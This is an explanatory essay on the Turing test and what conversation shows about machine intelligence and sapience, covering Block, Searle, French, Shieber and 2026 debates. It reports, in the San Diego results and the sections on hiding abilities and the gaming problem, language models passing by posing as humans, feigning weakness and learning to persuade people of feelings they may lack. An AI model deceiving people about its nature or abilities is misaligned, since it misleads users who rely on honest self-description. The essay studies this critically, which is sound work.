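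The critics mostly want a measure to show what a system can do and whether people should rely on it. At the meeting, the philosopher Shannon Vallor said we should stop asking whether the machine is intelligent and ask what exactly it does. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, asked whether new tests should cover robustness, truth and reasoning. In August 2026, seven researchers developed a similar idea in the journal *Science*. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises their article for CHIA, the Cambridge research centre where one of them teaches. The researchers reject a single scale leading up to human level. They would ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable, and whether its use benefits society. These questions are useful to someone deciding whether to use a system, but the answers could not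 rank two systems by sapience.

### What the defenders want to measure

Some defenders of the test think that people's responses are what matters. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that language models may not be intelligent, but that whether we take them to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He sees a judge's readiness to be persuaded as part of the subject, not a fault in the test. Gonçalves accepts that language models pass, but observes that Turing also hoped for machines that would learn as children do and be modelled on the human cortex, which uses little energy. A win rate does not measure how a program learned or how much power it needs.

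The writer Calum Chace (2025) thinks the Turing test is best understood as a test of consciousness rather than intelligence. The biologist Richard Dawkins (2026), in *Is AI the next phase of evolution?*, agrees that it can reveal consciousness, and accuses people of changing the standard now that machines can pass. He asked the chatbot Claude for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a request Turing had used as an example, and received several, including one in Scots and one in the style of the notoriously bad poet William McGonagall.

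Dawkins also proposes a graded version, in which a machine that passes longer and more searching questioning should inspire a stronger conviction that it is conscious. Even a researcher who rejects that conclusion could record how long experts must question a program before identifying it as a machine, and so distinguish between programs that all pass after five minutes. But the scale would be only as good as the questioning. The Finnish judges spent half an hour or more on a game and did no better than chance.

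The most practical reason to keep the test is that people need to know whether they are talking to a machine. Jones, quoted in The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test*, warns that people should be much less confident that they can tell. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) start from the same concern in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including conversation, word association and describing pictures, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Humanlikeness is the right thing to measure when the concern is whether people can recognise a machine, even if a program achieves it by pretending to be bad at maths rather than by understanding the judge.

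## Whether passing shows human-level intelligence

A judge who takes GPT-4.5 for a person is wrong about what it is, but Turing and many later writers thought such a mistake would be a good reason to call the machine intelligent. Shieber (2004) compares this reasoning to checking whether a stick is a metre long by laying it beside a metre rule. Everyone agrees that sticks should be compared by length, but it is much less clear that conversation is the right way to compare intelligence.

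### The argument from other minds

Turing defended the inference in his reply to Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine could equal the brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that nobody can check this in another person either, and that people get round the difficulty with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". His argument has three premises:

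- People credit one another with thought because of what they say and do.
- A machine that passes the test provides the same evidence.
- The same evidence deserves the same conclusion, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that when we judge whether other people think, we rely on knowing that they are human and have human brains, as well as on what they say and do. In his analogy, a shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Companies train language models on human writing, so humanlike talk is weaker evidence of thought from a language model than from a stranger. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine, but not to ignore the evidence its conversation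 provides.

A few minutes of typing also seems to provide much less evidence than we have about the people we know. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that it can be enough, because a judge may ask about anything and no contestant can prepare for everything. A few well-chosen questions can therefore test a vast range of abilities. Dennett thought the test was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and challenged anyone to improve on it.

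The philosopher Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that success in Turing's imitation game is only one ability. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that conversation, unlike sucking up dust, draws on memory, arithmetic, the rules of games, some knowledge of politics and much else.

Dennett's claim about what a judge could find out is a good reply if the judge asks about these things, but few of the San Diego judges tested knowledge or reasoning.

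Whether a machine that converses like a human must be as intelligent as one depends on what intelligence is. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) contrasts having a cold with being fluent in Italian. A schoolboy can fake a cold by coughing, because a cough is only a symptom of the infection. But nobody can fake fluency by speaking perfect Italian for an hour, because speaking it that well is fluency. If intelligence is like fluency, passing a sufficiently demanding conversational test shows that a machine has it, but if intelligence is like a cold, a machine could pass without it.

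### Evidence without proof

Moor avoided this choice by treating a pass as inductive evidence, which later discoveries can outweigh. For example, one would have to reconsider after learning that a hidden person had operated the machine by remote control. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the evidence varies in strength. Many long games with skilled judges and varied human contestants should raise confidence far more than one short game with beginners.

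Bayes' theorem gives the size of the increase:

odds of intelligence after a pass = odds before × (chance that an intelligent machine passes ÷ chance that an unintelligent machine passes)

Suppose someone wants to know whether a hidden contestant is GPT-4.5 with its persona or ELIZA. In San Diego, GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73% of its games and ELIZA won 23%, so a single win multiplies the odds in favour of GPT-4.5 by about three. Ten wins in ten independent games would multiply them by about 100,000. Repeated wins can therefore quickly rule out a program like ELIZA.

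It is harder to rule out a program that converses much better than ELIZA but still isn't intelligent. Nobody can say how often such programs would pass, because people disagree about whether any exist. Some would say GPT-4.5 is one. More games would give a more accurate win rate but wouldn't settle this disagreement.

Shieber describes a 1978 exchange on this point. The philosopher Douglas Stalker argued that Moor was inferring intelligence as the best explanation of the machine's success, and that a better explanation was that the machine was following a program. Moor replied that intelligence explained the success at least as well. The two explanations can both be true, since a machine might be intelligent because of the program it follows. Stalker's objection has nevertheless come up again in the debate about language models.

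### A table with an answer for everything

In 1956, the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy described the standard counterexample, a machine with a prepared response to every possible input. They remarked that one could in principle build such a machine, and that it would pass Turing's test without doing anything people ordinarily call thinking (quoted in Shieber, 2006, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*).

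*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Its programmers imagine everything a judge could type in the first message and store one sensible reply to each, perhaps the one that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. They then do the same for everything the judge could type next, and continue until they have covered every possible conversation lasting an hour. During the test, the machine finds its place in the table and prints the stored reply. Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence on display belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

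The table would have to be enormous. If the judge types 100 words in all, each from a vocabulary of 20,000, the number of possible sequences is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

The table needs a reply to every possible sequence of words. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but a judge is free to type gibberish, and in San Diego that was one of the better ways to catch a machine. Even without the gibberish, the table would be too large to store. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about five bits of information per word, so there are about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, plausible sequences of 100 words. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold only about 10¹²⁰ bits.

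McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers a longer test, with 50 exchanges in an hour and up to 500 characters in each message. Even after restricting the judge mostly to common words, he finds more than 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. He estimates that the full lookup table would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 10²²²⁷⁸, from a later version of his paper.

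Block anticipated the objection that no lookup-table machine could exist. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the table could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, under current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. But Block's argument requires only that the table be conceivable. If it is, passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. Copeland and Proudfoot answer that Turing didn't need a logical guarantee, because he claimed only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the imitation game think.

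### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber accepts Block's logical point and asks what a judge could establish about a machine small enough to fit inside the universe. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another by repeatedly answering questions that it would probably get wrong if its claim were false.

For example, suppose a prover claims that two very large networks have different structures. A sceptic secretly picks one, scrambles its labels and asks which it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the structures differ, but if they are the same, the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers can make the sceptic almost certain that the structures differ, without a conventional proof.

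A judge can use questions in the same way to test for a general ability to converse. Shieber supposes that a contestant has this ability if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, and that the judge requires success in three-quarters of a random sample. The chance that a contestant without the ability succeeds in k conversations is then less than e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, 1 in 140 million for 300, and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. (Shieber prints 1 in 10 billion for 300, which does not follow from his formula.)

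Shieber calculates that even a lookup table of 10²⁰⁰ bits, his generous estimate of the capacity of the universe, could not cover conversations longer than about 140 words. A machine that can handle most conversations of that length, which take less than a minute to speak, must be doing more than looking up memorised answers.

The same calculation shows that current language models are not lookup tables. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At the usual 16 bits each, they hold about 6.5 trillion bits, and a table of that size could not cover conversations longer than about nine words. LLaMa could still be combining memorised fragments. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument, and that some other argument might show that passing the test is not sufficient to establish intelligence.

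His proof also requires the judge to sample from all possible conversations. Judges who make small talk sample only a small part of them, and can show that the machine has a general ability only within that part. In an extreme case, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo", the judge keeps to subjects that the machine handles well, and the transcript still looks impressive. People who read only the transcripts therefore have reason to be more cautious than the judge, who knows whether anyone arranged the questions.

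An outsider could also be helping the contestant. Block describes a man who knows little about chess but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. A machine could likewise pass by forwarding the judge's questions to a person, so the experimenter has to isolate the machine.

### Is the table unintelligent?

Most writers accept Block's comparison with a toaster, but McDermott does not. He imagines a program that models a human mind and that everyone agrees is intelligent. Programmers often speed up a slow program by working out its answers in advance and storing them. If they did this automatically for every conversation the program could have in an hour, they would end up with Block's table. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the faster version with them.

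The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami makes a different objection to Block in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He argues that we can tell Block's machine lacks intelligence from its linguistic behaviour, without looking at how it works inside.

A follower of Block could answer McDermott that the thinking took place when the original program worked out the answers, and that the table only plays them back, like a recording of a song. If so, intelligence went into making the table, and it is not a case of good conversation without intelligence. Block said much the same when he credited the programmers.

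Language models learned from an enormous amount of writing by intelligent people. A model deserves little credit for reproducing a clever remark from that writing, but more for answering a question nobody has asked before. A judge needs to ask unusual questions to tell which the model has done.

### Searle's Chinese room

Block left open that a machine with the right internal processing could be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that no program could understand anything merely by running. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to send back. The rules are so good that they take him for a native speaker, but he does not understand a word. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that it need not understand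 anything either.

If he is right, no conversation could show that a program understands. Shieber notes that someone who already believes machines cannot think will not change their mind, however much conversational evidence builds up.

Critics of Searle reply that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the man, the rulebook and the notes together understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics can reply that this shows only that Searle himself would not understand it, since he might unknowingly be running a system that does.

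It is hard to rely on intuition about Searle's Chinese room, because no person could do a large language model's calculations by hand. LLaMa-3.1-405B needs about 800 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word, which would take a person about 25,000 years at one per second. This does not refute Searle, but people who find it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese are probably imagining a much simpler rulebook.

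Others suggest giving the program cameras and limbs, so that it can connect its words with things. Searle replied that signals from a camera would only be more symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad adopted the suggestion in his "Total Turing Test", in which a robot must converse and also do everything that people can do in the physical world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any machine could pass the text version but not Harnad's. GPT-4.5, which has no body, seems to be such a machine, at least when the text test is limited to five minutes.

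Searle also considered the argument from other minds. He replied that the issue is what we attribute to other people, not how we know they have it. The distinction is fair, but it also works against him, because if understanding is more than the ability to use language well, he has to explain how we recognise it in people without appealing only to how they talk.

### French's objection

Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too hard. He accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought no machine would pass without having lived a human life. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals, and where philosophers count something as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters, bats and bees would all fail this test even though they fly.

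French's judge exposes the machine by asking about associations that people pick up without noticing. For example, French expected most English speakers to agree that the made-up name "Flugblogs" would be a bad one for a breakfast cereal and that "Flugly" would be a good one for a teddy bear. The judge could also ask how well a pen would serve as a weapon, or a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. French thought people's answers depend on so many small experiences that nobody could write them all down for a computer.

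He also proposed measuring how quickly contestants recognise words. People take less time to recognise a word after seeing a related one, so a machine without the same associations would show a different pattern. But Turing separated the judge from the contestants to exclude this sort of clue, and an experimenter could hide the response times.

French may have overestimated how much people agree about invented names. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Turing test reports that one of its two authors thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear because it sounds like a rude word he knew at university. The entry also suggests that children would probably be delighted to eat a cereal called "Flugblogs."

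Language models cast more doubt on French's prediction. They learned the associations from text by people who had lived human lives, without anyone having to list them, and two models passed in San Diego. He seems to have been wrong that a machine needs a human life to pass an ordinary conversational test. The San Diego judges did not run his rating games, however, and a judge who did, with survey results for comparison, might have caught the models. If he was also wrong about the rating games, his argument that passing guarantees intelligence is weaker, because he based it on how much a machine would need in order to pass.

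### Hiding abilities that people lack

French worried about what an intelligent machine would lack, but too much ability can also give a machine away, as it did in ChatGPT-4's answers in the ten-game test. To pass, a machine has to hide that ability, as Turing's imaginary contestant did by adding slowly and getting the sum wrong.

McDermott points out that a program imitating Aunt Bertha must also imitate her timing. If a judge asks it to add 347 and 702 and then to divide 40,803 by 203, it should take longer over the division. Its table must therefore store a time for every character of every reply, although the timing doesn't improve the answers.

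A machine with exactly human abilities could score 50%, and so could one that hides far greater abilities. A machine could also pass despite serious weaknesses in anything the judge did not ask about. Human-level performance in a conversation is not the same as human-level intelligence, which also includes, for example, the ability to work on a difficult problem for months.

Hiding an ability may take some intelligence, because it requires knowing what people find hard. But if a person wrote the persona prompt, some of the credit belongs to that person.

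The need to pretend also makes failure hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds. It would lose as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine, however intelligent it was. A machine can therefore be intelligent without passing. People fail the test too. Every time a judge picked GPT-4.5 as the human, the judge also picked a real person as the machine, but that does not mean the person could not think.

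Even so, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti wrote in 2020 that failing the test disqualifies an AI from being intelligent, while passing does not qualify it. The first half of this claim is wrong, because an intelligent machine that honestly said it was a machine would fail. The second half is right if they mean that passing doesn't guarantee intelligence, since Block's table could pass without being intelligent. In practice, whether a pass is a sufficient sign of intelligence depends on how demanding the test was. Passing an hour of searching questions from several experts would be far better evidence than passing five minutes of small talk.

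### The claim of February 2026

Few people now argue from the Turing test alone that machines have human-level intelligence. In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and treat conversation as one part of the evidence. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin is a machine learning theorist, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the San Diego tests) is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science and philosophy.

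They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous reports that they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They also use the argument from other minds, saying that we infer other people's understanding from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than by looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines in the same way.

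Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that they consider:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert level | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

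Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models already reach the first two tiers. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate counts toward the lowest tier. Chen and colleagues do not require the superhuman tier for human-level intelligence, because hardly any human would reach it.

Some who argue that passing shows human-level intelligence answer objections by comparing language models with people. Language models make things up, but people have false memories and often state them with confidence. Language models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people did not think him less intelligent for it. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess player who took ten years to reach master level is as good as one who reached the same level in a year.

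The answer about chess is convincing if the question is how well a system performs now, but less so if intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly. The comparison with Hawking is weak because he had a body and many years of experience moving around in the world before his illness. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, also notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it an anthropocentric bias to demand tasks that involve a body.

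### The replies

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as equal black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, and we have no rival explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence. But engineers built language models, and Vannacci thinks that statistically predicting the next piece of text is enough to explain what they do. Establishing that a model is intelligent would require behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

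This is close to Stalker's reply to Moor, and it has the same difficulty. Every machine's behaviour has a mechanical explanation, so no machine could meet Vannacci's condition, although he says he does not rule out artificial general intelligence in principle. By the same reasoning, a complete account of the brain would put human intelligence in doubt. "Predicting the next piece of text" also explains little, because it describes the model's output but not the calculations that produce a correct proof. Leon Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

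In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term "artificial general intelligence". It originally meant an agent's ability to achieve goals reliably in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that high test scores do not show this ability, because developers can train models for the tests. They cite Goostman as a program that passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

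The same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had not seen before, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident and the models did not.

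These examples support a weaker conclusion than Marcus and his colleagues draw. The researchers in the news study found the difference by looking at more behaviour, namely how confident the models were when the evidence was poor, and a judge could ask about that in a conversation. The examples are therefore a good argument for testing a wider range of behaviour, but unlike Block's table, they do not show that behaviour could never be enough.

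Part of the reply is also out of date. Marcus and his colleagues played down the mathematical results of early 2026 as recombinations of existing techniques on sometimes obscure problems, and said that models struggled with long tasks. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The reply's argument about reliability is stronger, because a system can do both and still make mistakes that few people would make.

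Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* extends Maudlin's worry about imitation fruit to criticize the industry. Turing treated language as a sign of thought, but companies now design systems to produce that sign. This is a fair objection to relying on fluent conversation, but it is less persuasive about a correct solution to a hard problem, because a system cannot produce one merely by sounding intelligent.

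Other critics doubt that the question has a single answer. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities". On that view, AI may have reached the human level in one sense but not another. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the assumption that a system either has a cognitive ability at the human level or lacks it. People also differ in these abilities, so a model's failure on some puzzles does not show that it cannot reason at all.

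A machine could also reach the human level in conversation by thinking differently from people. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) suggest that if language models think at all, they probably do so purely by association, without reasoning. A model's win rate in a Turing test could not confirm or refute this.

### Rapaport's two judges

*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) helps explain why people who have seen the same models disagree so much. Rapaport borrows Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In a friendly conversation, an ordinary person talks to the machine, implicitly compares it with other ordinary people, and has no reason to doubt it. In aggressive probing, an expert looks for weaknesses and compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human, with most or all of the features experts associate with intelligence.

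Rapaport thinks that language models pass with the first judge and fail with the second. Both judges may be right, because they use different standards. But the second standard is too high for a claim about human-level intelligence, because most people would fail it too. Chen and colleagues complain about this double standard. A fairer expert would probe the machine just as hard but compare it with a real person.

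He also argues that people act as judges without knowing it. Someone who accepts an AI-generated answer at the top of their search results has treated it like an answer from a knowledgeable person. Rapaport thinks that passing a Turing test is irrelevant to whether people should take a system's answers at face value, and he is right that a fluent system can be wrong. But his emphasis on whether people take a system to be intelligent does little to help measure progress, because people could come to trust a machine more while its abilities stayed the same.

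### How much of the case rests on conversation

Very little of Chen and colleagues' case depends on the San Diego result. It is one piece of evidence in their lowest tier, and without it they could still point to the millions of people who hold adequate conversations with language models every day. Their case does need the expert tier, because the remaining evidence would show only that a model can chat convincingly for a few minutes, which is far too little to support a claim about general intelligence.

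The expert evidence also avoids several problems with the Turing test. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on how the reader expects a person to sound. The system does not have to hide its abilities, and a persona prompt telling it to use slang would not help it. Olympiad problems are new each year, so memorised answers are less of a worry, although a new problem may resemble old ones.

Conversation can still provide some evidence of human-level intelligence, because general intelligence requires breadth and a judge is free to range more widely than an examiner. But judges would have to use this freedom far more than they did in San Diego to provide much evidence.

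Some objections to Turing's inference apply only to the conversational test, while others also apply to success in mathematics. Someone who rejects the 73% result because the judges were easy to fool can consistently be impressed by a gold medal in mathematics. But someone who rejects it because the machine is only following a program, as Searle would, has to reject the gold medal too.

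## What a conversation can show about sapience

Solving problems is a large part of intelligence, but sapience also takes understanding and sound judgement. A person can win a gold medal in mathematics and still be a poor judge of character, money or risk. Sapience also differs from sentience, the capacity to feel. A mouse probably feels pain but lacks the understanding and judgement that sapience takes. A machine might likewise have feelings without reasoning well, or reason well without having feelings, so neither is evidence of the other.

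### Sapience as giving reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks of sapience as the ability to give reasons and to answer for what one says. He contrasts it with "the mere sentience we share with many nonlinguistic animals". In *Inferentialism Normative Pragmatism*, Brandom (2018) argues that a sentence gets the kind of meaning that matters for sapience from its role in reasoning. A claim can serve as a reason for other claims, and a listener can ask for reasons to believe it.

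A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and may be as reliable as a child. But only the child is making a claim, because the child also knows that a red ball is coloured and isn't green, and that a red lamp overhead would be a reason to take the claim back.

*A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) describes Brandom's picture of sapience as a layer cake. Simple performers, such as the parrot, are at the bottom. Rational beings, in the layer above, can make moves in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Logical beings, at the top, can also put the reasoning itself into words, for example by saying that one thing follows from another.

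In this game, a speaker who makes a claim commits to it and to whatever follows from it. The speaker is entitled to the claim only if there are good enough reasons for it. The other speakers keep track of what each speaker has committed to and whether they are entitled to it. Brandom says in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* that being rational means being able to tell good reasons from bad ones in practice.

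On this account, conversation is the right place to look for sapience. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom calls Turing's test a "talking test" and takes the central claim of artificial intelligence to be that a computer could really say something.

### Sapience as wisdom

Some engineers have used "sapience" to mean wisdom. *Towards computational sapience (wisdom)* (Mayorga, 2003) proposed computational sapience as a new field. *Toward Artificial Sapience: Principles and Methods for Wise Systems* (Mayorga and Perlovsky, 2008) collected philosophical, historical and engineering chapters on what a wise system would be like and how someone might build one.

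Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account that draws on psychology in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for handling problems that calculation can't solve, perhaps because the goals conflict or the probabilities are unknown. People often cope with such problems with rules of thumb, but the rules can conflict too. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice in some situations.

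A wise person therefore also needs ways of choosing between the rules and checking their results. These include knowing what one doesn't know, seeking other points of view, balancing people's interests and deferring to those who know better. In one example from Johnson and colleagues, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

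They also observe that solving tricky integrals and composing beautiful sonnets do not strike us as wise. Turing's sample questions, which included a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem, would have revealed very little about a machine's wisdom.

Both accounts suggest signs that could appear in a single conversation, and others that take much longer to show:

| Account | Signs in a conversation | Signs that need a longer record |
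|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Defends a claim under challenge, withdraws it for a good reason, accepts what follows from it | Keeps commitments, stands by earlier claims or explains the change, accepts responsibility for mistakes |
| Wisdom | Admits ignorance, asks for missing facts, considers other people's interests | Judges well when it matters, seeks help at the right times, is right about as often as its confidence implies |

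Anyone can say "I don't know", so the words alone are weak evidence of knowing one's limits. Calibration is better evidence. For example, when a calibrated speaker is 80% confident, the speaker is right about 80% of the time. After checking ten such claims, a judge would know the true rate only to within about 25 percentage points. Narrowing this to about 8 points would take a hundred claims, which is too many for a five-minute game.

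Promises are even harder to check. A contestant that disappears after five minutes can promise anything.

### How a judge could probe for reasoning

Suppose a judge tells the contestant that accidents at a road junction fell from twelve to six in the year after the town installed a speed camera, and asks whether the camera worked. The contestant says it did, because accidents halved, and that the town should buy five more.

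The judge tries a bad objection: "My brother says the council only wants the money from fines." A contestant that reasons well replies that this may be true, but the council's motives don't change the number of accidents. The judge then tries a better one: "They put the camera there because the year before was so bad. Six is the usual number." The contestant withdraws its claim, because accidents would probably have fallen back to about six anyway.

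The judge then asks about the five extra cameras, and the contestant has to notice that its recommendation depended on the claim it has just given up. When the judge finally asks whether speed cameras work in general, the contestant says it can't tell from one junction and would want to compare similar junctions with and without cameras.

A contestant that gave way to good and bad objections alike would be agreeable rather than reasonable, and one that gave way to neither would be stubborn. A judge could measure how well a contestant tells good objections from bad ones with the sensitivity formula that Arsal and colleagues applied to human judges. H would be the share of good objections that make the contestant back down, and F the share of bad ones. A contestant that backs down for nine out of ten good objections and eight out of ten bad ones has a sensitivity of 0.4. One that backs down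 for seven out of ten good objections and one out of ten bad ones has a sensitivity of 1.8, although it concedes less often.

The judge would need fresh examples, because a language model has probably read about misleading accident figures. Johnson and colleagues recommend replacing psychological tasks that already appear in the models' training data with problems that have the same structure but look different. They want testers to examine the reasoning as well as the answer, since an answer may please a judge for the wrong reasons. This is difficult with language models, whose explanations often do not match the process behind their answers.

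### What the usual verdict leaves out

A judge in a Turing test can ask all these questions, but the judge's task is to decide which contestant is human, not which one reasons better, so the score does not record how well they answered. Many people would insist that the camera worked, or back down at the first mention of someone's brother, and the judge would still be right to call them human.

If the machine handles both objections perfectly and the person handles neither, a judge with realistic expectations of people may well pick the person as the human, and the machine would then lose because it reasoned well. Some San Diego judges similarly took ignorance as a sign of being human.

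Someone could still score the evidence in the transcript separately. Psychologists who study wisdom already present people with a social dilemma, ask them to reflect on what should happen next, and score their reflections. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting from these tasks to evaluate machines. This would be an oral examination rather than an imitation game, because the machine would no longer have to imitate anyone.

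### Can a machine answer for what it says?

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) draws on Brandom to argue that no conversation, however good, could show that a language model has undertaken a commitment. To undertake one, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge them, sanction them and withdraw their trust. When a chatbot makes a false claim, the people who use or deploy it must answer for the consequences.

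Fenoglio says that greater abilities do not make a model a responsible speaker, though mistaking it for one is more serious when the model is more powerful. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position of a responsible speaker.

If he is right, a contestant that handles every objection well has shown only that it can produce the right sentences. But his condition concerns a speaker's position among other people, so it is a strange way to measure a program's progress. A law that made AI agents liable for their contracts, for example, might change their position without changing the programs.

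Human contestants in a Turing test, like the machines, face few consequences for what they type. A judge who credits the humans with commitments is relying on knowledge of people's lives outside the test. Conversation can test whether a speaker can tell good reasons from bad, but it cannot show that the speaker is answerable for what it says. Someone who thinks sapience requires both therefore needs more evidence than a transcript.

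*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the difficulty that a language model's processing does not fit Brandom's account neatly, because he gives priority to whole statements and the model works with continuous quantities. This objection is weaker, since nobody has found whole statements in the firing of brain cells either.

### Jefferson's demand and Turing's oral examination

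In his 1949 Lister Oration, Jefferson required a machine to write a sonnet from "thoughts and emotions felt" and to know that it had written it. He denied that any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fused or misery at its mistakes, though he thought it would be easy to make one "artificially signal" such feelings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Jefferson conflates several ideas. Knowing that one has written a sonnet is a kind of self-knowledge, and so relates to sapience, while grief relates to sentience.

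Turing's reply also gave an example of the oral examination, or *viva voce*, that people already accept from one another. The examiner asks about a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the candidate says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's cheerful hero, would not mind being compared to it. The candidate replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

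This exchange is an excellent test of sapience in Brandom's sense, because the candidate defends a choice of words, finds a new reason when the old one no longer applies, and answers an objection by drawing a distinction. It is a much weaker answer to Jefferson's demand for feelings, because someone who had never felt cold or cheerful could have learned to give the same answers from books.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that if a machine gave the right replies, we would naturally also take them as evidence of pleasure or grief. That inference was more plausible in 1950, when no machine had learned from millions of pages describing pleasure and grief.

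### The gaming problem

Language models can reproduce the signs of feeling whether or not they feel anything. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, calls this the gaming problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, he argues that when an animal such as a mouse behaves as though it feels something, the best explanation is that it does. A mouse does not know what people find persuasive, but a language model may have learned everything it needs to persuade them.

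Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* discusses Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said one of the company's language models might have feelings. The model's replies might have come from real feelings or from learning what convinces people, and more replies of the same kind could not show which.

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* that chatbots sometimes claim to be conscious simply because they have learned from so much human writing about consciousness and emotion. A model can therefore make this claim without trying to deceive anyone.

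Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, compares the humanlike talk of language models to mimicry in animals. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, which predators avoid because they are toxic. Someone who knows the viceroy is a mimic cannot infer from its wings that it is also toxic. It might be, but showing that would require separate evidence. Similarly, training a language model to imitate human text undercuts the usual inference from humanlike talk to consciousness, but does not show that the model is not conscious.

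The persona prompt in San Diego added another layer of mimicry, because the experimenters chose the character for its effect on judges.

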